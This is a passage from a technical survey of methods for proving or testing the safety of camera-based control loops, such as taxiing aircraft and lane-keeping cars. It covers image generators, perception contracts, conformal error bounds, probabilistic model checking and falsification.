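These proofs cover some image sequences that would not occur in reality, because the latents may take new values at every step. For example, the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead and back within a tenth of a second. Constant light is one of the allowed sequences, so a verified cell is also safe in constant light. However, a falsified cell may be safe in practice if the crash occurs only when the light flickers.

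This caution should be only a small drawback in a heavily damped loop such as the taxiing aircraft's, where errors that change direction do hardly more harm than constant ones. It should be a larger drawback in a loop that tends to oscillate.

### From the generator to the camera

No theorem relates the images from any of these generators to those from a camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they trained and tested their models only on simulated frames. Geng and colleagues also say that their certificates hold only for the loop that contains the generator. An earlier version of their work added a margin estimated from sampled runs of the original system, which gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability.

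The evidence that the generators are close enough therefore comes from comparisons. Katz and colleagues found that the perception network's estimates scattered similarly on real and generated images, and that simulated aircraft starting from nine positions followed similar paths with either kind of image. These checks are useful, but like ordinary testing, they cover only a sample of the possible images and runs. Pixel errors are even harder to interpret. The best taxiing model that Akinwande and colleagues trained has a typical error of 3.2 per cent of the brightness range, slightly larger than the deliberate changes that took the aircraft off the taxiway.

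The method still covers far more than separate simulation runs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with a generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they value an analysis that goes beyond simulations and tests. In their benchmark, random simulations had found no crash in 6,537 cells. The later procedure found a crash in one of those cells and proved the other 6,536 safe for every starting state and every permitted sequence of images, which no number of random runs could have done.

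These proofs are sound for the images the generator can produce, but even an infinite set of generated images may leave out something a real camera would record on a drive in the rain. The proofs are most useful for finding weaknesses in the controller and for identifying the states where a failure would require an image that the generator cannot produce.

A failure found with a generator is also easier to transfer to the real system than a proof. An engineer can confirm the failure by reproducing one run on that system, and Akinwande and colleagues cite an experiment in which failures detected with a world model did carry over to a real robot. Before transferring a proof, the engineer would need to know that no real image causes behaviour outside the range that the proof allows.

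The proof applies to the real system if, at every state, the perception network's estimate from the real image falls within the range of estimates that the generated images produce. The generated images need not match real ones pixel by pixel, because the controller receives only the estimate. Since the proof allows the latents to change at every step, it then covers each real step. An engineer can check this condition on recorded images by comparing a few numbers per image. If the range of acceptable estimates is known, the generator is unnecessary.

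## Proofs that rest on a measured bound on perception error

A *perception contract* lists, for every true state, the estimates that the perception stage may give. The proof uses it in place of a camera model or an image generator. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is off by at most 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

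Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows in state x. The loop is safe if two conditions hold:

- *Conformance:* in every relevant state and environment, the real perception stage gives an estimate inside M(x).
- *Correctness:* the loop stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives at each step.

Correctness depends only on the contract, the controller and the plant. All three can be written as formulas, so software can prove correctness. Conformance also depends on the camera and the scene, so researchers test it on images for which they know the true state.

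The allowed error can depend on the state and on the direction of the error. When the taxiing aircraft starts 8.8 m from the centre with its nose pointing outwards, an estimate 1 m too close to the centre sends it over the edge, but an estimate 2 m too far out only makes it turn back harder. A single error limit for all states would have to be below 1 m everywhere, whereas a contract can apply a strict limit only where the aircraft needs one.

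### Why the argument is not circular

Conformance has to hold in every state the aircraft reaches, but those states depend on the estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Refining Perception Contracts* that this may seem circular. They respond by establishing conformance over a region that is certain to contain the reachable states. This region can be very crude, because the proof then narrows it down.

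For example, suppose engineers test the taxiing aircraft's perception across the full 20 m width of the runway and find that its combined error never exceeds the equivalent of 0.5 m. By the calculation given earlier for this loop, if the aircraft starts on the centreline, errors of that size cannot push it more than about 0.5 m away. The aircraft therefore stays within a strip about 1 m wide, well inside the 20 m that the engineers tested.

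The proof goes one step at a time. The aircraft starts inside the computed reachable set. Its perception conforms there, so the real estimate is in M(x). The computed set for the next step allows for every estimate in M(x), so it must contain the aircraft's real next state. The same reasoning applies to each later step. This argument requires conformance only at states inside the computed set. That set depends on M, not on the network, so engineers can compute the set before the aircraft moves.

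If even one estimate falls outside M(x), the proof no longer covers what happens next. The aircraft may still be safe, but it may also leave the computed set.

### Working back from the safety requirement

A wider contract is easier for a network to satisfy but makes safety harder to prove. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, look for the widest contract that still lets them prove the loop safe. Their main example is a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. A large network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image. Other software then fits curves to the markings and calculates the car's distance from the lane centre, d, and its heading error, ψ.

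The team first chose a requirement that keeps the car in its lane when perception is perfect. They defined the tracking error as √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, and required that it never grow from one step to the next. The car starts at most 1.2 m from the centre and at most 15 degrees askew, so its initial tracking error is at most about 1.23. If the error never grows, the car stays within about 1.23 m of the centre, and the lane's edge is 2 m from the centre.

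They then divided the states into cells and built the contract for each cell in two stages. First, a linear regression on sample images predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values, including any consistent bias, and this estimate becomes the centre of the allowed set. An optimisation program then finds the estimate nearest this centre that would make the tracking error grow from some state in the cell, and the set's radius is slightly less than the distance to that estimate. With 160 cells, the calculation took about 7 seconds per cell. A separate program checked the contract together with the controller's C code, which can differ slightly from the equations.

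The resulting contract is correct by construction, but LaneNet is not guaranteed to satisfy it. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often it does, using at least 300 test images per cell, drawn from three types of road in daylight and at dawn. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were inside the allowed set, but almost none were near the centre of the lane.

This result is less alarming than it looks, because the requirement is strictest in the safest part of the lane. A perfectly centred car has a tracking error of zero, so any steering caused by a wrong estimate makes the error grow, and the allowed set shrinks almost to a point. When the requirement was only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the gap at the centre disappeared. Conformance remained low where the car is far to one side and pointing further out, and those states are dangerous. An earlier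 version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), also showed the influence of the requirement. When the tracking error counted only distance, the gap became a band along the whole centreline, whatever the car's heading.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, start from the observed estimates instead. They keep the pairs of true and estimated values that are safe, and a learning program builds a decision tree (a nested series of yes-or-no questions) that accepts all of them. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would violate the safety requirement. If it finds one, the program adds the pair as an example to reject and builds a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds no more violations.

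The questions in the tree are simple, such as whether the sum of the true and estimated distances and headings exceeds 0.163. People can read such a contract, but Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could have written it by hand. Their proofs have a small gap because rounding and approximation sometimes led the solver to return pairs that the contract already excluded. If it found no genuine violation besides these, the team accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this does not technically prove it safe.

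In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) also derive the requirement, but without looking at the network. They first check that the controller and the plant are safe with perfect perception. An algorithm then computes the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the estimates that still keeps the rest of the system safe. This condition stays the same when the network is retrained, and it never rules out an estimate that the modelled loop could have tolerated. A contract fitted to data may be stricter than necessary, so a network that violates it may still be safe.

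Astorga and colleagues object that the full set of tolerable estimates may be too complicated to express in any simple logic. The weakest-assumption method avoids this problem by using a model with discrete states, but its result depends on how well those states represent continuous motion.

### Landing an aircraft in changing light

So far the range of lighting and road types has been fixed in advance. Li and colleagues (2023) instead let an algorithm find the range in which a proof succeeds. Their main case is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up, on a slope of 3 degrees. Six numbers describe its state, three for position and one each for yaw, pitch and speed. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or abandon the approach and try again.

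The perception stage has two steps. A network marks keypoints on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation then estimates the aircraft's position by comparing them with their known positions on the ground. Li and colleagues consider this combination well beyond what tools for verifying networks can handle, so they treat it as a black box and compare its estimates with the aircraft's true position.

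The environment has two variables, ambient light strength and sun angle. The algorithm, DaRePC, begins with the full range of both. It samples states and environments, runs the perception software on the resulting images, and fits a contract in which the centre and radius of the allowed set vary with the state. It then computes the reachable set under that contract.

If the whole reachable set stays inside the boxes, the proof is complete. If the whole set lies outside them at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If the set lies only partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes the environments in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, and fits a new, tighter contract. It always keeps one environment in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state.

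Li and colleagues prove that this process ends if the contract conforms, the contract converges to the network's actual estimates as the range of environments narrows, and the aircraft either meets the requirement or violates it by some margin.

For one set of starting positions, the proof succeeded after 12 rounds. Those rounds had removed much of the range with very dim or very bright ambient light, leaving an irregularly shaped range. Perception failed when ambient light was close to normal and the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway's direction, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the keypoints. It worked at the same sun angles when ambient light was much weaker, because the sunlight made up for the dimness. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both results.

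The algorithm reported a counterexample for a second set of starting positions with a wider range of heights. All 30 simulated flights from the states and environments it identified violated the requirement.

### A drone that remembers earlier images

The other case is a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates. Its images come from a photorealistic model of the team's laboratory, with varying fog and brightness. A *particle filter* estimates the drone's position and yaw. It keeps many guesses of both, updates each guess using the drone's equations of motion, and favours those that best match the latest image.

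| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of narrowing the environment | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples used to fit the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulations in the remaining environments that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Conformance during those simulations | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulations in the removed environments that broke the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

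The drone's starting positions filled a cube only 2 cm wide. More than a quarter of the sampled estimates lay outside the contract, so for the drone the simulations are better evidence of safety than the proof. The simulations also support the algorithm's choice of environments, because the drone nearly always failed in the ones the algorithm removed.

The particle filter also does not quite fit the definition of a contract, because M(x) depends only on the current state, while the filter's estimate also depends on earlier images. A drone that reaches a gate after a sharp turn may have a worse estimate than one that arrives at the same point in a straight line. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned route. Their conformance figure applies to drones that roughly follow that route, and conformance might be lower for a drone that has strayed from it.

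In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) return to the landing system with a stronger requirement. They check that every allowed estimate reduces a measure of the aircraft's distance from its intended path until the aircraft is within a few metres of the path. The proof therefore has no time limit. It uses simplified equations of motion, in which the controller sets the aircraft's speed and rate of turn directly. The team found a range of conditions with a valid contract both for simulator images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

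### From single frames to a whole run

Quanta Magazine reported in early 2024 that the group behind these contracts had proved the safety of lane-tracking and landing systems, and that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft that year. The group's proofs show that a system is safe if its perception satisfies the contract, but its evidence that perception does so is a percentage measured on samples.

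Both Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to allow for chance in the sample. With n independent samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.015, so the true figure may be up to 1.5 percentage points below the measured one. Even a perfect score would guarantee only 98.5 per cent.

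The step-by-step proof applies to a run only if every frame conforms. If each frame conformed with probability 0.985, independently of the others, all the frames in a 100-frame run would conform only 22 per cent of the time.

The inequality gives a weaker guarantee than necessary when every sample conforms. If none of 10,000 independent samples fails, an exact calculation guarantees 99.95 per cent conformance with the same confidence. At that rate, and still assuming independence, every frame would conform in about 95 per cent of 100-frame runs but only 63 per cent of 1,000-frame runs, which are about as long as the simulated landings. None of the contracts that Li and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score.

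In practice, perception errors are correlated across frames because consecutive images are nearly identical. If glare hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose that glare makes perception fail in every frame of 1.5 per cent of flights, and that perception never fails on the others. The per-frame conformance figure is still 98.5 per cent, but 98.5 per cent of flights now conform throughout, instead of the 22 per cent expected if errors were independent over 100 frames. The remaining flights are much more dangerous than flights with a few scattered errors, because the controller never receives a good estimate that would let it recover. If instead every flight of 100 frames had one or two bad frames, no flight would conform throughout. These cases can have the same per-frame figure, so a guarantee for whole runs needs a method that samples whole runs.

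The landing simulations show that a loop can meet its requirement even when some estimates fall outside the contract. Of roughly 30,000 estimates in the 30 flights, 410 were outside it, an average of about 14 per flight. Only one flight left the computed reachable set, and all 30 met the requirement. The proof allows for the worst permitted estimate at every step, so the loop can tolerate some estimates that are slightly worse. However, 30 successes in 30 flights are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent.

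Dependence also affects the measurement, because ten thousand frames from ten flights may contain little more information about the weather than ten samples. The researchers avoided this by drawing states and environments at random in a simulator, which is much harder to do with a real aircraft. The inequality also assumes that the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn. Hsieh and colleagues used a separate test set, but Li and colleagues (2023) fitted the contract and measured its conformance on the same samples. With about 40,000 samples and a simple contract, reusing the samples probably has little effect, but a strict guarantee would need new ones.

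The figure also depends on which states and environments the researchers sample. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how closely their evenly spread samples resemble real driving. Li and colleagues say their guarantees make sense only if conditions in use match those in the sample. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by combining the proof with a check that the model used in the proof fits where the system will operate.

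### Locating the fault

Even without a proof, developers can test conformance to a contract by using accurate positioning equipment to check whether an estimate lies inside M(x).

This check can reveal dangers that an ordinary test drive would miss. A car on a dry road may stay in its lane despite a bad estimate that would have been dangerous at a different speed or on a wet surface. Astorga and colleagues point out that a contract can cover those other conditions, so engineers can detect the bad estimate even though nothing went wrong. They also suggest using contracts as targets for programs that generate difficult images. But each test needs the true state, which usually means driving in a simulator or at a site with extra sensors.

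A contract also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If an aircraft leaves its computed reachable set, they can check whether each recorded estimate was in M(x). If one was not, perception is probably at fault. If all of them were, the fault must be elsewhere, perhaps in equations of motion that left out a crosswind.

For a chain of networks, the contract has to be more detailed so that engineers can identify which stage failed. The landing contract covers only the final position estimate, so engineers cannot tell from a violation whether the network misplaced the keypoints or the geometric calculation magnified a small error. A second contract could limit how many pixels each keypoint may be from its true place in the image. Engineers could then test the network and the calculation separately, and use the calculation's sensitivity to convert the pixel limit into a limit on the position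 error.

Contracts can also be used after testing, while a car is driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies them in reverse to work out which true states could have produced the current estimate.

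## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Two kinds of method give a probability that a whole run succeeds, which a percentage measured frame by frame does not show. The first measures errors over complete runs, finds an error limit that should hold in, say, 95 per cent of future runs, and computes which states the system can reach if errors stay within that limit. The second replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, and calculates the probability that the loop fails.

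### A limit from ranked errors

The first kind uses *conformal prediction*, which turns errors in past runs into a limit for the next run. Suppose engineers taxi the aircraft along the runway 19 times and record the largest perception error in each run. If they do a twentieth run in the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any place when all 20 are ranked by size. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, and a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the largest of the first 19.

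With N past runs and an allowed failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error. The argument works for any network, camera and distribution of errors.

The guarantee requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that their results would be equally probable in any order. This holds for independent runs in the same conditions but not for consecutive frames of one run, so researchers rank whole runs. The errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way.

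The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of past runs the engineers might have collected. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, point out that an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. With 100 past runs, the limit has a 43.6 per cent chance of covering less than 95 per cent of future runs, although the shortfall is usually small. A stricter version sets the limit at an error higher in the ranking. With 59 runs, for example, a limit set at the largest error covers at least 95 per cent of future runs with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

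### The cost of treating steps separately

One limit for the whole run is often too loose, because the worst moment determines it for all the others. An alternative is to set a separate limit for each time step. The guarantee must then hold at all the steps together, and the usual way to ensure this is to add up their failure probabilities (the *union bound*).

For a run of 90 steps and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, the limit at each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/90, or 1/1,800. With N past runs, the chance that a new error at a given step exceeds all the earlier ones is 1/(N + 1), so the engineers need at least 1,799 runs. With exactly 1,799, the limit at each step is the largest error that any run produced there. With fewer, the method gives no finite limit.

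Much of this caution is unnecessary. If the same few runs are bad at every step, the chance that a run is bad somewhere is no higher than the chance at one step, but the union bound adds that chance 90 times. A newer method avoids the union bound by weighting the error at each time step and ranking runs by their largest weighted error. It chooses the weights using a separate set of runs.

### Limits that depend on the state

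*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) argues that perception error often depends more on where a machine is than on how long it has been running. If different runs reach a difficult place at different times, an error bound that depends on time has to be wide at all those times, while one that depends on the state only has to be wide in that place.

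They tested the idea on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car is too weak to climb a hill directly and must first roll back up the opposite slope. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel greyscale image, and a second, small network sets the thrust. The controller also receives the car's true speed, because a single image does not show speed. The study therefore leaves out errors in estimating speed.

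The team simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They used 500 of the rest to divide the track into regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly kept the better half of a large set of candidate divisions, then combined and randomly altered them. The algorithm favoured tight limits where the car spends most time and in the early steps, since early errors have the longest to grow.

The researchers used the remaining 1,500 runs to set the limits. For each region, they recorded the largest error in each run while the car was there, and ranked these errors. Using separate runs to choose the regions and to set the limits matters because regions fitted to particular errors would make those errors look smaller than new ones.

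The union bound now applies to regions instead of time steps. With seven regions, each limit must hold with a probability of 99.29 per cent, which requires at least 139 runs instead of 1,799.

A program called Verisig then computed the reachable sets, allowing any error within the limit for the car's current region. By the same step-by-step argument as for perception contracts, the car stays inside these sets unless an error exceeds its limit, which happens in at most 5 per cent of runs.

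Geng and colleagues extended the method and compared it with the time-based one. The total width in the table is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all 90 steps. The track is 1.8 units long.

| Limits | Total width | Largest width at any step | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By state, 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By state, 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
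| By state, 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| By time, best result | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the total width by about a fifth but took more than five times as long as the time-based method. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, the software must follow each part separately, and more regions mean more borders. With two or three regions, the sets were wider than the best time-based ones.

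The size of the computed set depends on where the region borders lie as well as on the number of regions. In the earlier study by Waite and colleagues, the set grew to 0.939, more than half the track's length, with a single limit for the whole track. Seven regions of equal size reduced this to 0.203, and seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm reduced it to 0.115.

### A racing car with a filter in the chain

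Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a longer chain of components, in a model of a racing car one-tenth of full size. A lidar scanner measures 21 distances to the walls, and a network uses them to estimate the car's distance from its intended path and its heading error. A particle filter then combines these estimates with the car's equations of motion. The controller uses only the sign of the combined error to steer 15 degrees left or right.

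The particle filter's output depends on earlier readings, which made the filter awkward to describe with a perception contract. That is not a problem here, because the team measured the error at the end of the chain over complete runs. The limit covers the network and the filter together, but it does not show which caused an error.

The car had to take a corner in 50 steps, or five seconds. Perception errors were largest near the corner, so the researchers divided the track in two dimensions. The total area of the reachable sets was almost the same for the state-based method (2.456 m²) as for the best time-based result (2.469 m²). But the state-based method showed that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, about a centimetre more than the time-based method could show. The two methods took similar amounts of time, 213 and 196 hours.

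Most of that time went to analyzing the controller rather than the borders between regions. When the combined error could be either positive or negative, the car could steer either way, and the analysis has to follow both possibilities. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by grouping similar ones and enclosing each group in a larger set. The analysis took 213 hours with at most 300 branches and 49 hours with at most 25, but the lower limit increased the total area to 3.885 m² and reduced the proven distance from the walls to 9 cm.

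### What the 95 per cent covers

With a 95 per cent guarantee, the car may crash in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, because it can stay safe even when an error exceeds its limit. But 95 per cent is low for an aircraft, and raising it takes many more runs. A guarantee with a failure probability of one in a million needs at least 999,999 runs with one limit, and about seven million with seven regions.

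The guarantee is also an average over starting states. Waite and colleagues collected their runs from a range of starting positions, but their main comparison computed reachable sets only for the middle fifth of that range. If all the bad runs started there, they would make up 25 per cent of the runs from that fifth.

The guarantee applies only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. Waite and colleagues trained the perception network on images with different levels of contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 runs to imitate worse conditions. The guarantee still held because the runs used to set the limits contained the same blur. It would not cover fog that first appeared after the system entered service. If one future run in ten had such fog and perception always failed in it, the limits would hold in only about 85.5 per cent of runs.

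A new controller also invalidates the guarantee, even if the camera, the network and the weather stay the same. The new controller may take the car to places that earlier runs seldom visited, or keep it longer where perception is poor, so the engineers would have to collect new runs. Waite and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to study runs recorded under a different controller, as well as how a guarantee obtained in simulation could carry over to a real machine.

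Huang and colleagues offer a partial answer for systems without a perception network. They predict each run from its starting state and control inputs, then rank the prediction errors. For a linear plant, a new controller can change these errors only if the prediction model is inaccurate. In their experiments, sets computed from the errors still contained more than 99 per cent of runs on average after the controller and starting states changed. Sets based directly on the observed states did worse. The method does not solve the problem for a camera, whose errors depend on where the vehicle goes.

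### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

The second kind of method keeps the probabilities of individual mistakes. Păsăreanu and colleagues used it on Boeing's TaxiNet. They divided the 16 m width of the taxiway into five position classes and the permitted headings into three: left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it put each true class into each estimated class. Such a count is a *confusion matrix*, which developers routinely produce anyway. The result for heading was:

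| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network recognised a left heading nearly always and a right heading only about half the time. The researchers suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. The network identified the aircraft's position correctly 84.2 per cent of the time at the centre, but only 25.4 per cent at the far left and 35.6 per cent at the far right. They attribute the good result at the centre to training images in which the aircraft mostly followed the centreline.

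The tables replace the camera and the network in a simplified model of the loop. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random, using the probabilities the tables give for the true classes. The controller chooses left, straight or right, and the aircraft moves to a new class. A *probabilistic model checker* then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end off the taxiway. Unlike repeated simulation, this calculation gives the exact probability for the model. It took less than a tenth of a second, and the size of the network does not affect it.

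In the published model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. Nearly all the risk is of leaving on the right. For that to happen, the controller first has to turn right by mistake, which has a probability of 26.6 per cent and usually happens because the network has mistaken a straight heading for a left one. The controller then has to go straight twice when it should turn left, with probabilities of 19.9 and 17.2 per cent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91 per cent. The mirror-image sequence on the left adds less than 0.01 per cent, because the network recognises left headings so well.

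The model is very coarse. It puts an aircraft 5 m from the centreline in the same class as one 7.9 m away, which is 10 cm from the edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues reply that the system is at an early stage and that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing is retraining the network in response to the tables. The researchers also describe the result as an average-case analysis rather than a worst-case one. They consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers between neighbouring points on a planned route.

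### Rejecting doubtful images

The same study tested a *run-time guard*, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The researchers used 5,554 other images to find patterns of activity inside the network that always accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One such pattern occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejected images in a row, it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 images. The average error on accepted images was 10 per cent smaller in position and 19 per cent smaller in heading than on the full set. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls from 0.91 to 0.40 per cent. This probability falls by a larger proportion than the average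 error because the guard makes all three mistakes in the sequence less likely.

The model assumes that each new picture has the same 82.1 per cent chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. Ten rejections in a row then have a probability of about one in 30 million. In practice, bad pictures tend to follow one another, so handovers to the pilot could be much more frequent.

### Uncertainty in the table

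The percentages in the table come from a sample, so the true ones may differ. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the number of images behind each entry to compute *confidence intervals* for the probability of failure. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, the intervals for the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves all lay below 4 per cent, and the guard made them narrower. This calculation was much slower than the first and did not finish within two hours for longer runs.

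To make the calculation feasible, the researchers also left out every mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left gave an estimate to the right of the centreline, so that mistake has a probability of zero in the model. Its true rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and it would make the aircraft steer further left and off the taxiway. In the one case where the researchers could do the calculation both with and without such mistakes, leaving them out made very little difference.

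Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with a range that allows for both limited data and variation within the coarse classes. If perception gets worse towards the edge of a class, the class average is too optimistic for a vehicle at that edge. They prove that, when the model checker uses the least favourable values in these ranges, the resulting estimate of safety is, with high probability, not too optimistic. In tests on a simulated emergency brake, simpler models did not always meet this standard.

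### Errors that persist

The tables also assume that the network's mistakes at one step are independent of its mistakes at the next. Suppose that, in the three-move failure, whatever made the controller miss the first correction, such as glare, always makes it miss the second too. The third probability in the sequence then becomes 100 per cent, and the total risk rises from 0.91 to about 5.6 per cent, even though the table stays the same.

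Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examine lighting, one cause of persistent errors, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each group. The network estimated the heading class correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They then computed the probability of failure over 40 steps, where the light could change after 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

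| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Using a single table amounts to assuming that the light changes at random at every step. The resulting risk, 30.7 per cent, is about ten times too high for a run in bright light and far too low for one in the dark. An operator who saw only that figure might reject the system even for use in bright light, where the risk is much lower.

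The method analyzes each condition once, then combines the results for any sequence of conditions. For each condition and starting state, the software computes the probability of failing within 20 steps and the probability of ending in each of the other states. The risk of a sequence is the risk in its first part plus the sum, over all states, of the probability of surviving into that state multiplied by the risk from there. The first calculation took about 80 seconds for both kinds of light, and any sequence then takes almost no extra time.

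The researchers also give a rule for sequences that nobody can predict. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely states that is still true after each 20-step part if it was true before. If the risk within any one part is then at most ε, the risk over k parts is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright light alone, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6 per cent for ten parts. If the light can switch between bright and dark in any order, ε rises to 0.306 and the limit for ten parts rises to 97 per cent, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

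They applied the same method to a simulated racing car with lidar, using track segments in place of lighting. Failure meant hitting a wall or taking too long. When it started in the middle of the track, the car failed with a probability of up to 33.8 per cent over four left turns and 6.9 per cent over four right turns. It never failed on straight segments, however many there were. Watson and colleagues say that readers should take the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified. They expect more accurate models to give lower figures.

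Separate tables capture only the differences that the engineers thought of. Within the dark condition, the model still draws an independent error at every step, so it cannot represent a shadow that confuses the network for ten steps in a row. Adding more conditions would help, but each one needs enough images for every state.

A table adapts more easily to a new controller than a conformal limit does. It lists mistakes state by state, so the engineer can rerun the calculation with the new controller in the model. This works as long as the images in each class remain typical. If the new controller keeps the aircraft close to the outer edge of a class, the old percentages may no longer be right.

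### Training a controller for a partly probabilistic guarantee

Another method uses probability only for the starting state and assumes the worst case for the images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this choice in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* because driving records show where cars usually start, but nobody can list the possible images with their probabilities.

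One method replaces the camera with a learned image generator that has ten latent variables. It draws 2,000 starting states at random and tries to prove, for each one, that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps whatever values the latent variables take. A slightly stricter form of the inequality that bounds conformance from a sample then applies to whole runs. With 99 per cent confidence, the share of safe runs is at least the share of successful proofs minus 3.6 percentage points. If every proof succeeded, at least 96.4 per cent of runs would be safe at that confidence level. Persistent errors do not weaken this guarantee, because each proof covers every sequence of generated images.

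Ma and colleagues also train the controller to make these proofs succeed more often. They begin with a network that imitates a well-tuned conventional controller. During training, they penalise the network for departing from this behaviour and for wide computed bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane. The program stores the starting states that are hardest to prove safe and returns to them often. It starts with proofs over a few steps and gradually lengthens them.

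The team tested the method on the taxiing aircraft in X-Plane, on lane-following in CARLA, and on a small physical car in a model city. In all three, it gave a higher guaranteed probability of safety than three other ways of training a safe controller. Its controllers stayed about as close to the centre of the lane as the others did in ordinary driving.

The guarantee also assumes that every real image lies within a fixed distance of some image the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues say that in practice this requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator, but they do not prove that either condition holds. To adapt the generator from CARLA to the physical car, they used only 400 hand-labelled photographs. The images are only 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the team lists the low resolution and the small number of latents as limitations of the current method.

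## Searching for failures in simulation

An engineer who only wants to know whether the machine can fail can run the real perception code in a simulator and search for a run that breaks the safety rule. This search, called falsification, is simpler than a proof, which needs a mathematical model of the camera. Falsification works with networks of any size because it only has to run them.

The search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. If the rule is that the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, the score can be 10 m minus its largest distance from the centreline during the run. A run that strays at most 7 m scores 3 m, and one that reaches 12 m scores −2 m. An optimiser varies the starting position, the weather or the images, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the score is negative.

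One confirmed failing run proves that the system is unsafe in the simulator, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that it is safe. Katz and colleagues make this point about their nine simulated taxi runs, all of which ended safely near the centre.

### Searching only where perception decides the outcome

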